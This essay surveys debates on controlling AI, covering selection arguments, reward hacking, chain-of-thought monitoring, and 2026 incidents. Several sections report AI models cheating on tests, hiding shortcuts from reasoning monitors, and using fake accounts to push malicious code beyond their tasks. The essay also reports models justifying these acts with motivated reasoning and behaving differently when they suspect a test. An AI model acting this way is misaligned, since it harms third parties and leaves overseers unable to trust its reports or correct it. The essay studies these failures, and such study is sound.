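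Boudry and Friederich set aside another worry, which philosophers call instrumental convergence. Whatever an AI is trying to do, it will usually do it better if it stays switched on, gathers resources and gains influence, so it might seek power without any evolved drive to do so. Domestication doesn't directly address this worry. Instrumental convergence also weakens their reply to the objection that a clever AI could work out how people select models and hide its selfishness until after release. They answer that such an AI would have to be selfish already, so the objection assumes what it needs to prove. But an AI whose only aim was to raise a company's revenue would not be selfish in their sense, because it wouldn't value its own existence for its own sake. It would still have a reason to hide its plans from anyone who might change that aim.

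### Competition between breeders

Hendrycks's argument is harder to answer when it concerns the people who do the selecting. A developer might prefer a cautious AI but release a bolder one because a competitor is about to. Boudry and Friederich respond that airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer because passengers, regulators and courts punish carelessness. The bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988 exposed serious security failures, and the settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Early critics of nuclear power expected competition to erode its safety standards, but nuclear power has become one of the safest sources of energy per unit produced. Hendrycks also cites aviation, but he adds that its rules resulted from fatal accidents, whereas rules for AI would have to be in place before such accidents happen.

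Boudry and Friederich admit that AI differs from these technologies. Reactor engineers can concentrate on a few well-understood failures, such as a loss of coolant, while a general-purpose AI can go wrong in countless ways. Engineers also know how a reactor works, whereas AI systems often surprise their makers. Boudry and Friederich don't think either difference would favour selfishness, because people with some foresight would still be choosing. This seems right about selfishness as an instinct, but it is less reassuring about harm in general, because an AI may harm people who never bought it, whereas plane crashes harmed the airlines' own customers.

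There is also a technical reason to doubt that the market has much direct influence on a model's aims. Market selection acts on finished models, whereas gradient descent adjusts billions of weights in each one, so a round of selection shapes a model's aims far less than a round of training. However, the market also selects companies and their training methods, which can affect what gradient descent optimizes for.

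The answers to three questions would help to decide between Hendrycks and his critics. The first is whether new copies of an AI exist because a person decided to make them. The second is whether customers, regulators and courts penalize an AI that gathers power, or whether customers pay extra for it because it gets results. The third is whether the people choosing can detect that an AI is gathering power. But evidence wouldn't settle the whole disagreement, because the two sides define selfishness differently. Even perfectly obedient AI agents would reduce people's influence if they spread through the economy because they cost less than human staff. Hendrycks would call these agents selfish, Boudry and Friederich would call them domesticated, and both descriptions would be accurate.

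*Evolvable AI*, a 2026 paper by the evolutionary biologists Müller and Szathmáry and the AI researcher Steels, distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment. According to the news site Stuff, the three recognize that breeder-like control makes catastrophe less likely, but think that an AI could always escape and go feral. It could then improve faster than any animal, since it could pass on what it had learned and redesign itself without waiting for chance mutations. They propose centralized human control over AI reproduction that is "absolute and complete", according to a statement from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research in Hungary.

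Boudry partly shares this view, despite the titles of his replies. In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), he repeats his earlier warning that superintelligent AI reproducing without human supervision could gravely endanger human societies. In a second essay, *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, he agrees with the three researchers that the debate focuses too narrowly on when AI will match human intelligence, and that the ability to evolve may be a more important milestone. But he argues that the researchers overstate how close a dangerous Darwinian process is.

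In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answer with the precautionary principle, which holds that scientific uncertainty is not a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. The principle is a good argument for cost-effective limits on self-copying, though it is not evidence that the danger is close. Boudry has little reason to oppose such limits, because his optimism depends on people keeping control of reproduction.

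Someone would have to notice when that control was weakening. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, argue that regulators can't use the distinction between breeders and ecosystems until somebody turns it into measurable thresholds. They propose an "evolvability risk assessment" of both a model and the whole system of agents around it. Assessors might check, for instance, whether agents can start copies of themselves, whether the copies keep what the originals learned, and whether the copies that earn the most get more computing time. If all three were true, Lewontin's conditions would hold without a breeder.

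### Traits the breeder can't see

Even a breeder with full control over reproduction can't see everything that selection changes. Darwin wrote that "Man can act only on external and visible characters," whereas natural selection acts on the whole organism. Boudry and Friederich mention potatoes that became poisonous during breeding when a dormant gene became active again. The breeders had selected for other traits and didn't know about the gene.

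A calculation shows how much depends on the link between what breeders measure and what they want. Suppose that a breeder wants dogs that are gentle with children at home, but can only observe how calm they are with a judge at a show. Assume that both traits vary equally and that puppies fully inherit the average of their parents' traits. The breeder lets only the calmest 38% or so of the dogs reproduce, which makes the parents one standard deviation calmer at the show than the average dog. (A standard deviation is a measure of typical spread.) The next generation will be one standard deviation calmer with judges. The change in gentleness at home is

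change in hidden trait = r × change in visible trait

where r is the heritable correlation between the traits, running from −1 to 1. If r is 0.8, the dogs become 0.8 standard deviations gentler at home. If r is 0.2, they gain only 0.2, and if r is −0.2, they get slightly worse. At the dog show, all three litters would look equally good.

Breeders who select for show behaviour improve it more than they improve gentleness at home, and the gap widens with each generation. If the correlations stayed constant for ten generations, show behaviour would improve by 10 standard deviations, and gentleness at home by 8 in one case and 2 in another. Real animals would run out of variation before then, and the correlations would change.

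For an AI developer, the visible trait might be how honest a model's answers look to raters, and the hidden trait might be how honest the answers actually are. The two are probably highly correlated while raters can check the answers, but the correlation could fall once the model's knowledge exceeds theirs. It could drop almost to zero for a model that detected every test and behaved well only during tests.

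More tests can help. Suppose two tests each have a correlation of 0.5 with the hidden trait and none with each other. Selecting for a combined score one standard deviation higher moves the hidden trait by about 0.71 standard deviations, compared with 0.5 for one test. This supports Boudry and Friederich's point that a widely used AI faces many different selectors, each with their own requirements. But the tests have to be different enough. If their correlation with each other is 0.9, because they miss mostly the same things, combining them moves the hidden trait by only 0.51 standard deviations.

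### Access to every weight

In their 2023 essay *AI is easy to control*, Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope argued that developers' direct access to an AI's workings makes it much easier to control than people are, and they put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1%. Parents, they say, can only influence a child's brain from outside, through example, reward and punishment, and a rebellious child may do the opposite of what they intended, yet most children turn out reasonably well. Somebody who could observe and modify everything in a brain could calculate which changes would produce the behaviour they wanted, and AI developers are in roughly that position. They can also decide what a model sees, test an intervention in many simulated situations, and reset the model's memory each time so that it can't adapt to the experimenters.

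Belrose and Pope apply this to the fear that an AI might secretly plan to kill people. A secret plan takes up circuitry that the network could use to improve its score, so gradient descent should tend to dismantle the plan and reuse the circuitry. This is a good argument if the plan lowers the model's score during training. It is weaker if the plan barely lowers the score, and it fails if the AI scores well because it wants to pass its tests and get out.

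Developers can have access to a model without understanding it. Steven Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, agrees that developers can view and adjust any of a language model's weights. But he says that if a model reliably answers "apple" to some question, it might take decades of work to explain satisfactorily why it didn't answer "banana". By contrast, if an aeroplane tended to pitch left in thin air, its designers could probably find out why quite quickly.

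In *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”*, Nate Soares (2023) accepts that people could eventually understand what happens inside AI systems. But he expects that partial understanding would first help them make the systems more capable, and that somebody would then build a dangerous AI before anyone knew enough to align it.

Pope replied that Soares had misread the essay, whose argument had almost nothing to do with interpreting the weights. He wrote that adjusting a system directly gives better control than influencing it from outside, even if the person doing it "has no idea how the system functions internally". Pope is right that training works without such understanding, as modern language models show. But his argument then depends on the score. Developers who can't interpret a model can push it very hard towards a higher score, and they then face the breeder's problem with a much more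 powerful tool. They can't act on a hidden trait unless they have some way to measure it. Access to the weights would help greatly with that if they could read a trait such as dishonesty directly from the model's internal activity, but that would require some understanding of how the model works.

Byrnes objects more broadly that Belrose and Pope draw their evidence from large language models, while he expects the most powerful future AI to work more like a brain. The language models he describes don't change their weights while they think, whereas a person's brain changes slightly after ten minutes on a hard problem. If an AI learned continuously like this, he argues, any experiment on it would be open to question as soon as it had read something new. He also notes that people can harbour a secret desire for years without their brains erasing it. For AI trained much like language models,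 he finds many of the optimistic claims plausible, and many of the pessimistic ones too.

Belrose thinks the argument holds for nearly any AI that developers align by adjusting its weights directly, not just for language models. Developers could let the AI learn for a while in different environments and see what happens. She concedes that continuous learning is less stable than ordinary training, but says instability harms an AI's abilities as well as its alignment. A sceptic would have to show that it harms alignment much more than abilities and that developers wouldn't notice. She also sees no reason to expect the human reward system to erase all secret desires.

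Another reader challenged Byrnes's newspaper example, arguing that someone who had studied a person's mind and behaviour for a year, and could reset their memory and try again, would still know a lot about them after they read the newspaper at breakfast. Byrnes agreed that one newspaper would probably be harmless, but he meant years of learning on the job, as when a company founder has to keep mastering new fields. He doubted that a standard test beforehand could cover everywhere such an AI might end up. Belrose's answer works well for short periods but less well for whole careers. Unlike with a founder, though, developers could keep testing each copy during its career and restore an earlier version if its aims had drifted.

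Users can steer a model too. They have often found "jailbreaks", prompts that get a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. Belrose and Pope count these as a form of control, since a person is still directing the model. That is a fair objection to the idea that the AI itself is escaping, but builders have little lasting influence over a model that follows whoever steered it last. Byrnes adds that even an easy method of control protects people only if everyone uses it. He expects some people, hoping to win a war, make money or just see what happens, to build an AI that badly wants something.

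### Are learned values close enough?

Perhaps developers don't need such precise control. Grace (2022) points out in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* that people's values differ, and would probably still differ after any amount of reflection. "Human values" therefore describes a region in the space of possible values. A future controlled by an AI with values in that region would be no worse for any given person, on average, than one controlled by other people. A wider region includes beings with worse values who behave acceptably because it benefits them, as many unpleasant people do. The question is then how far an AI's learned values are from the ones its developers intended, a distance Grace calls d, and how large d can be before it is dangerous.

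Grace thinks d could be very small. People also seem to learn many of their values from examples, and developers can reduce d by supplying more data. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, had argued that value is fragile because, under values that lack one component, such as boredom, the best possible future might be the same perfect moment repeated forever. Grace replies that faces are fragile in the same sense, since a face without a nose looks terrible, but AI systems that learn from photographs almost never leave out the nose. Forgetting a component is the kind of mistake a person makes when writing down values from memory. Grace did once see an AI-generated face of neon green goo, but she expects developers could make such failures rare if they cared to.

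Grace says d could be larger for two reasons. The first is that any finite set of examples leaves some error. The second, more serious reason is that training might produce an AI that understands its situation and only pretends to have the intended values, in which case its real values could be almost anything. Her optimism about d depends on avoiding such an AI.

Soares's main objection is that the hard part is making an AI care about what people want. Nobody disputes that a capable AI could learn what people want, he says, and an image generator's skill with faces is evidence only about learning. Pope answers that his and Belrose's claim was about the order in which an AI learns things. He argues that human values are easy for an AI to absorb and connect to its decisions, so it would be aligned before it was capable enough to destroy civilization. Researchers can test this prediction about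 training at least in part, and Soares's distinction between learning and caring doesn't refute it.

Soares also describes an AI that has learned to think exactly like the mathematician John von Neumann. It might use von Neumann's reasoning to conclude that it isn't human, that strange beings are trying to use it, and that it should work out what it really wants before helping them. If so, a mind that thinks like a human can still reach unfamiliar conclusions when its motives are different. Byrnes suspects that people's motives come largely from innate drives, including those behind compassion, and that nobody yet knows how to write these drives down. He gives evolution most of the credit for children turning out well. RLHF instead captures roughly the preferences of adults, so it could teach a model an adult's sense of humour without giving it whatever makes a baby laugh.

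The objection about small errors applies even to an AI that does care. An image generator produces typical faces, which resemble its training data, and an AI's learned values might be equally good in typical situations. But an AI that searches for the best possible plan is looking for an extreme case, and the plan with the highest score may be one that its learned values badly overrate. Suppose the values overrate one plan in a million so badly that it scores higher than any good plan. An AI that considers 100 random plans has a 0.01% chance of finding such a plan. An AI with the same values that considers ten million has a 99.995% chance of finding at least one, and if it always takes the plan with the highest score, it will choose a bad one.

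Small differences in aims can also cause conflict over resources. In Grace's example, one person wants everything to be red and another wants everything to be a cube. They could agree on red cubes, but if there isn't enough energy for both projects, they become rivals.

Grace doubts that AI systems need to be such determined maximizers. No physical system can maximize perfectly, because the calculation is too large. She imagines a household robot that runs on a huge number of simple rules, such as moving north when it is in the hallway. It could keep a house tidy without ever looking for a strange new way to do so. AI systems might also care only about the near future. For example, an AI that only wants to win its current chess game gains nothing by gathering resources for next year. So developers could lower the risk by building systems that search less hard for ways to achieve their goals,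 as well as by teaching them better values.

Whether they will do so depends on what customers want. Many employers prefer someone who follows the rules to someone who pursues the company's success by surprising means, and a system whose side effects hurt its user would sell badly. Grace therefore expects the market to stop well short of full maximization. But she thinks it would probably still go further than is good for society, because some side effects would hurt people other than the user.

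## How far do today's developers understand and control what they build?

A developer who can adjust every weight in a model may still not know what the finished model will do. This is central to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's argument that developers don't control what they build, in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They describe AI as "grown, not crafted". Developers write the training procedure, which produces the model's behaviour when run at enormous scale.

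Developers can read every weight in a model, but they can't explain what each one is for, as an engineer can with the beams in a bridge, because the weights come from training and nobody chose them individually. If a model starts threatening users, its developers can't find a faulty line of code and correct it. They have to change the data or the score used in training, train again, and see whether the threats stop. Even if the threats stop, the developers may not know why.

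Something "grown" can still be under control. Farmers reliably grew wheat for thousands of years without knowing any genetics. But they planted much the same crop in much the same fields, whereas AI developers keep releasing new kinds of model, which customers use for tasks nobody tested. The objection that AI models are grown is therefore most serious for situations unlike those in training, and a real opportunity to take power would probably be one of them.

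Models that cheat at their training tasks are a small example of the problem. NIST, the US standards agency, explains that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for whatever scores well, can produce solutions its developers never intended. Researchers call this reward hacking. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), from MIRI, where Yudkowsky and Soares work, includes notes that OpenAI models wrote during training. One model's notes observed that the tests checked only what a program returned, then included thephrase "Let's hack" and a plan for the program to report success on certain inputs without doing the work. People had designed the training run and its tests, but the model still behaved in a way they hadn't asked for.

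### Pachocki's version

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, writes in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that AI is "grown more than designed", the product of repeating one simple optimization step a vast number of times. Researchers can find small mechanisms inside the result, as neuroscientists do in a brain, but they have no full description of how the whole works. He calls large training runs experiments, and says their results sometimes surprise OpenAI and become harder to interpret as the systems become more capable.

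Pachocki distinguishes between goal alignment (whether an AI tries to do what someone asks) and value alignment (whether it holds principles that still guide it when instructions are unclear or the situation is new). If a user asks for the cheapest flight to Rome, an AI with good goal alignment looks hard for one. If it also has good value alignment, it won't break into the airline's booking system to lower the price, even though nobody told it not to. Pachocki considers value alignment more important in the long run. He adds that future AIs must hold human values whether or not they believe people are supervising them.

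Pachocki describes two main ways to teach a model good conduct, and thinks both are fragile. In the first, as the model learns to complete tasks, a grader, usually another AI, also rewards it for following a written set of principles. This works well on average, but it depends on the training situations covering enough of what the model will meet later. He gives the example of an incident involving OpenAI's agents and the AI company Hugging Face. The agents kept to a rule against manipulating people, but took other actions outside their task that violated the spirit of what they had learned elsewhere.

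The second method uses what the model has learned from human writing. Developers add texts that encourage good conduct, or steer the model towards the well-behaved characters among the many it can imitate. But further training on very hard objectives can teach the model to adjust its good-sounding thoughts to permit whatever achieves the goal. Pachocki calls this reasoning in a motivated way.

Both failures concern generalization, or how a model applies what it learned in training to new situations. The essay *Giving AIs safe motivations* calls the most fundamental problem "generalization without room for mistakes". Developers can correct a model after it books the wrong flight, but they may not get the chance if it misapplies its training in a way that causes a catastrophe.

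*Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* reports that training models to cheat on tasks where cheating did only minor harm raised their rate of successful cheating on tasks where it did serious harm from 28% to 78%. Training them to cheat only on tasks without any oversight also raised the rate of cheating that required evading oversight, from 23% to 50%. All the tasks were artificial and similar in structure, which probably made it easier for the cheating to generalise. Still, the experiment supports part of the builder's advantage, since a modest amount of training changed the models' behaviour well beyond the training examples. It also means that developers who overlook minor cheating during training may be teaching models to cheat in more harmful ways.

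Pachocki writes that GPT-6 Astra is significantly better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But he sees no satisfactory theory of generalization and doesn't expect one soon without help from more powerful AI. He therefore thinks being able to check whether alignment methods worked is arguably more important now than the methods themselves.

### Reading a model's reasoning

OpenAI has mainly hoped to check its models by reading their chains of thought, the long working text that current models produce before they answer a hard problem. Pachocki argues that if developers reward only the final result, a model has no direct incentive to keep bad intentions out of this text. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, it hid the text from users, mainly to avoid pressure to make it look good.

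In the talk *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, the OpenAI researcher Tomek Korbak (2025) gave two reasons why monitoring a model's written reasoning works at all. Models of the current design have to write out their reasoning on difficult tasks, and they are bad at leaving things out even when told to. Korbak called this lucky. Earlier that year, *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) had described such monitoring as a "new and fragile opportunity". Korbak and Balesni's co-authors on that paper included Pachocki and researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta.

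By September 2026, Pachocki was reporting that OpenAI's ability to rely on this method was "progressively diminishing", for three reasons:

- Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people, other AIs and software tools. Developers have to supervise many of those messages, so pressure to look good leaks into the reasoning.
- Models are getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning and manipulating it.
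- Models have become much more capable without writing any reasoning down.

Developers can release a model without knowing about one of its abilities. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, points out that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro is unusually good at controlling its chain of thought, and that nobody knew this at its release because the test for it didn't exist yet.

An accident at Google showed that penalizing a model's reasoning can backfire. In one training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted by Cheng, hacking-related wording in the reasoning fell by 61%, but signs of actual hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% by the end.

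Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start of training, and that the 26% rise in telltale signs reflects an equal rise in shortcuts. It would have mentioned about 89 of the 100 shortcuts at the start, and about 80 of 126 by the end. A person monitoring the model would see mentions fall from 89 to 80 and might conclude that training was helping slightly, even though unmentioned shortcuts had quadrupled from about 11 to 46. Someone who counted only suspicious words would get an even more favorable impression.

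The run was small and wasn't part of any production model. However, in a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the scoring process, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the penalty was probably the cause. Training changed the visible trait while the hidden one got worse, as can happen in the breeding calculation. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) uses the case to explain why Google does not penalize what its models write in their reasoning. That restraint is a form of control, but it depends on every competing developer also leaving the reasoning alone, even though it would be easy to make it look better.

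### "Not explainable" and "not controllable"

Three days after Pachocki's essay appeared, the Chinese business and technology site Huxiu republished a reply by the WeChat account Dixian Siwei ("bottom-line thinking"), with a note that the views were the writer's own. Huxiu's *我们不能被硅谷“AI刹车论”吓住* (2026), roughly "We can't let Silicon Valley's 'AI brakes' talk scare us", attacks the word "grown" for casting engineers as gardeners, who are only partly responsible for a plant. The writer argues that people write the objective, filter the data, choose the optimization method, approve the computing budget, and decide when training stops and when the model is released. The writer also says that gradient descent is not like a seed sprouting, and that the part nobody understands is the layer of representations in the middle.

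The writer then argues that people may still be able to control a system that nobody can explain. For example, nobody can trace the full causal chain of a financial crisis, yet people don't conclude from this that the market economy has escaped human control and that stock exchanges should close.

This is a good reply to anyone who treats ignorance of a model's workings as proof that it is out of control. Exchanges can halt trading when prices collapse, and the halt works whether or not anyone knows why prices fell. Pachocki's own essay supports the writer's point about choice. He says that OpenAI could make its models better at mathematical research but gives priority to automating AI research. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in a commentary also titled *An Alien Mind*, accepts that developers can steer in this way. He would rather they chose mathematics or medicine, but notes that competition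 pushes them away from those fields.

The market comparison also exposes a weakness in the reply. Markets can do enormous damage before anyone gets them back under control, and people accept this because economies recover. Unlike a market, an AI could also behave differently because it is being watched, as individual traders may, and then its overseers might not know when to use the switch.

The writer also suspects a contradiction in Pachocki's plan. Pachocki admits that monitoring is becoming less reliable, yet he wants to build an automated AI researcher to work on alignment, which would mean using one thing he doesn't understand to understand another. The writer concedes that science has often advanced with tools nobody yet understood. Such a plan can work if people can check the AI's answers more easily than they could find them, as with many mathematical proofs. It is less clear that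 they could check a claim that a new model has good values.

Finally, the writer draws on Kant to argue that anything that acts on the world we experience must fit our forms of understanding, so an AI that redirects computing power or affects a power grid can't be unknowable in principle. The writer adds that people understand best what they have made themselves, and that deep learning lacks a mature theory of generalization, which more research can supply. But Pachocki wrote only that a theory seems unlikely soon, at least without more powerful AI, not that AI is unknowable in principle. Both agree that the theory is missing, and if it arrives after the dangerous systems, it will be too late to help build them.

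### Finding out in time

An off switch protects people if somebody notices the problem early enough to use it. Several incidents in 2026 tested this.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests advanced models for dangerous abilities. In July 2026 it tested several models on a cybersecurity challenge in a simulated network, in 122 runs with internet access on and some safety filters off. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, an AI agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organizations in 10 of those runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of the 10 were among the 43 runs of its model Claude Mythos 5. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a stranger's software project and used fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer.

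AISI staff noticed unusual data leaving their systems and contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports no real-world harm. Staff were therefore able to stop the activity once they knew about it, but it had already been going on for some time. UK AISI urges caution in interpreting the incident, partly because of how it had designed the test, and says the models are not sold in the configurations it used.

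Anthropic took longer to notice some of its own cases. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which the company's Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the real internet. A search of about 141,000 transcripts found three of the incidents but missed the fourth, which dated from January 2026 and which Anthropic found only in August. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that a first pass flagged, and found nothing else as serious. This review was much more thorough than human readers could manage, but it relied on one AI to recognize misconduct by another.

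Anthropic notes that AISI no longer gives models internet access by default in its cyber tests. Cutting off access limits what a model can do without changing what it would try to do. This requires no understanding of the model, so it is the kind of control the Huxiu writer has in mind. But developers can't apply it to most products, because customers want agents that use the internet.

The models in these incidents seem to have been trying too hard to finish the tasks people had given them. None of the incidents required an AI with ambitions of its own. The developers had evidently made the models persistent but had been less successful at making them respect limits.

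### Right answers, wrong actions

AISI researchers then tried to find out why Mythos 5 had attacked. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the incident in a simulation, starting just before the attack. They edited the summary of earlier progress that the model was working from, adding evidence that the target was a real person unconnected to the test. They then either let the model continue or asked it directly about the target.

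After about four such edits, Mythos 5 said more often than not that an attack would be harmful and outside its task. But when the researchers let it continue, it attacked in every observed run, even after 16 edits. These edits only gave facts about the target. When the researchers added a section that explicitly told it not to attack, it attacked in 3 runs out of 25.

This result is uncomfortable for anyone trying to shape an AI's aims, because the model could recognize the harm and describe it correctly. A developer who had only interviewed it would have been reassured. The case fits Soares's distinction between learning what people want and caring about it. Mythos 5 was not the only model to behave this way. Six of the seven models in this part of the study often attacked in situations where, if asked, they said that doing so would harm real people. For some models, the gap between what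 they said and what they did was smaller when the researchers asked only whether the target was real.

Mythos 5 also gave bad reasons for thinking its target was simulated. For example, it inferred from a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant that the project's maintainer must be an AI, although human programmers use such assistants too. The researchers listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid justification, and every one they observed supported the conclusion that would let the model continue. They see this as evidence of motivated reasoning, probably to finish the task. Such reasoning would also make monitoring harder, because a monitor that relied on the model's stated reasons might find nothing wrong.

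### Are newer models better, or better at spotting tests?

Järviniemi and colleagues also built 100 simulated scenarios in which a model working on a cybersecurity challenge could attack someone unconnected to the challenge. They tested eight models and recorded how often each reached the final stage, an attempt to deliver malicious code.

| Model | Developer | Runs with an attempted attack | Main reason the model gave when it didn't attack |
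|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% | Harmful or outside the task |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% | Harmful or outside the task |
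| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% | Harmful or outside the task |

Anthropic's models improved greatly after Mythos 5, while OpenAI's attacked more often with each generation. GPT-5.5 never attempted an attack, but mostly because it expected one to fail, so its perfect score is weak evidence of good aims. A more capable model with the same aims might have attacked.

The figure for GPT-6 Astra seems to conflict with Pachocki's statement that the model is much better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol. Both could be right, since he was judging the model as a whole and the study covered one kind of temptation. Astra also wrote in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, and it might have acted differently if they had seemed real. But Järviniemi and colleagues note that its attacks were outside its instructions even in a simulation.

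Anthropic's newer models pose the opposite difficulty, because they were much more likely than Mythos 5 to suspect that someone was testing their alignment. Mythos 5 considered this in only 2% of runs. The newer models may have had better aims, or they may have become better at recognizing tests. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't confidently attribute the models' behavior to alignment, and XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about the explanation.

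Suppose a model has the same aims as Mythos 5, attacks in 60% of the runs in which it suspects nothing, and never attacks when it suspects a test. For suspicion alone to bring its overall attack rate down to the 0.3% of Mythos 5.1, it would have to suspect a test in 99.5% of runs. If it suspected one in 70% of runs, the rate would fall only to 18%, and something else, such as better aims, would have to explain the rest of the drop. But researchers can count only the suspicions that a model writes down, and a model might recognize a test without mentioning it.

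Other tests also point to improvement. Some evaluators give models coding problems that are impossible to solve honestly, so any apparent success is a cheat. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's findings, reports a cheating rate of 37.5% for Claude Mythos Preview and 45.0% for the earlier Opus 4.6. When the instructions told the models not to cheat, the rates fell to 20.0% for Mythos Preview and 37.5% for Opus 4.6. On impossible tasks that involved operating a computer screen, a similar warning cut Mythos Preview's rate from 13.3% to 3.8% but raised Opus 4.6's from 24.0% to 31.6%. The newer model was easier to steer, which benefits whoever gives the instructions, but it hadn't fully acquired the aim of being honest, because it cheated more often when it wasn't warned.

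*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 leading models on long tasks that offered shortcuts, such as skipping a check or tampering with the scoring code, and found that one Claude model never took them. In December, *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) reported that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models were far less likely than earlier models to cheat on complex tasks. Developers identified an unwanted behaviour and made it much rarer, which would be hard to do if they had no understanding of what they were building.

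The improvement may not extend to unwatched situations. *Why do models task game* found that whether the Chinese model DeepSeek v4 Pro gamed a task depended on what it believed about oversight, how capable it thought the grader was, and whether it could get points for partial success. A low cheating rate under close supervision would be a poor guide to how such a model behaves elsewhere. A developer could learn more by varying what the model believes about who is checking and seeing whether the rate stays low.

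### Opening the machine

The Huxiu writer ends with a story from the *Liezi*, a Daoist classic. The craftsman Yan Shi presents King Mu of Zhou with a singing, dancing puppet. It makes eyes at the king's concubines, and the furious king wants Yan Shi put to death. Yan Shi takes the puppet apart and shows him that it is made of leather, wood, glue and lacquer. The writer advises doing the same with AI and letting outsiders look inside.

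Developers have to discover what the parts of a network do, whereas Yan Shi knew what every part of his puppet did because he had made it by hand. The smallest parts of a network are neurons, units that each combine numbers from other units and pass on a result. Researchers can interpret some neurons individually, but the standard view is that many others each help represent several unrelated concepts, so studying neurons one by one can explain only part of what a network does.

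If researchers could work out what most neurons do in the largest models, the objection that models are "grown" would be weaker, because people would know what many of the parts do even though nobody chose the weights for a reason. Belrose and Pope's argument about access to every weight would also be stronger.

However, a list of what each neuron does doesn't yet explain what the model is trying to achieve. An auditor could know every bank employee's job and still miss a fraud in which forty of them each did something ordinary. A model's aims, if it has any stable ones, may similarly depend on how thousands of neurons work together over a long task.

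The puzzle about Anthropic's newer models would be a useful trial. If researchers could find the neurons that respond when a model suspects a test, they could suppress those neurons and run AISI's scenarios again. If attack rates stayed near zero, that would be much better evidence of good aims than developers can get by watching a model that may know it is being watched. If the rates rose back towards 60%, the training would mostly have taught the model when to behave. Pachocki hopes to combine monitoring of a model's written reasoning and its internal activity, and this trial would need both because a model can suspect a test without writing that down.

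## Does the human role last once AI systems build their successors?

People now choose a model's training data, run its training, write its tests and examine its internals to check its aims. Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) reports a warning from Jack Clark of Anthropic that AI systems could soon be able to do all of this alone, in which case each Claude model might build the next.

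Recursive self-improvement of this kind could weaken the builder's advantage, because people would have less influence on each new system as earlier systems did more of the design. The advantage would last only if people kept enough understanding and authority to correct each new system, or if the aims they gave the first one carried over reliably to its successors.

### How much of the work AI already does

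AI research is mostly a cycle that researchers repeat many times. They think of a way to improve a model, design an experiment, write the code, run it on many chips while watching for faults, and interpret the results. If the idea works, they decide whether to use it in the next large training run. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that AI can take over any of these stages to different degrees, from suggesting a hypothesis to running the whole cycle. Research could therefore become almost fully automated without a single moment when AI took over.

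Automation has gone furthest in programming. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase in May. Before February 2025, when Anthropic released its coding agent, the share was in the low single digits. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality. In a poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much as they would have without AI, and Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

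Claude can also run experiments towards a goal that somebody else has set. Anthropic gave a team of Claude agents an open problem from safety research, which was whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Anthropic measured the gap between the strong model doing only as well as its weak supervisor (0%) and doing as well as if it had trained on correct answers (100%). Two human researchers closed 23% of this gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% of it in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing.

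The result is impressive, but Anthropic notes that it didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models, and that people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric. The agents also worked about ten times as many hours as the two researchers, assuming the researchers worked an ordinary week. The rubric may have helped most, because agents can try hundreds of ideas when a score shows which ones worked. Alignment research often has no such score, which is why Chan and colleagues warn that automation may speed up safety research less than other AI research.

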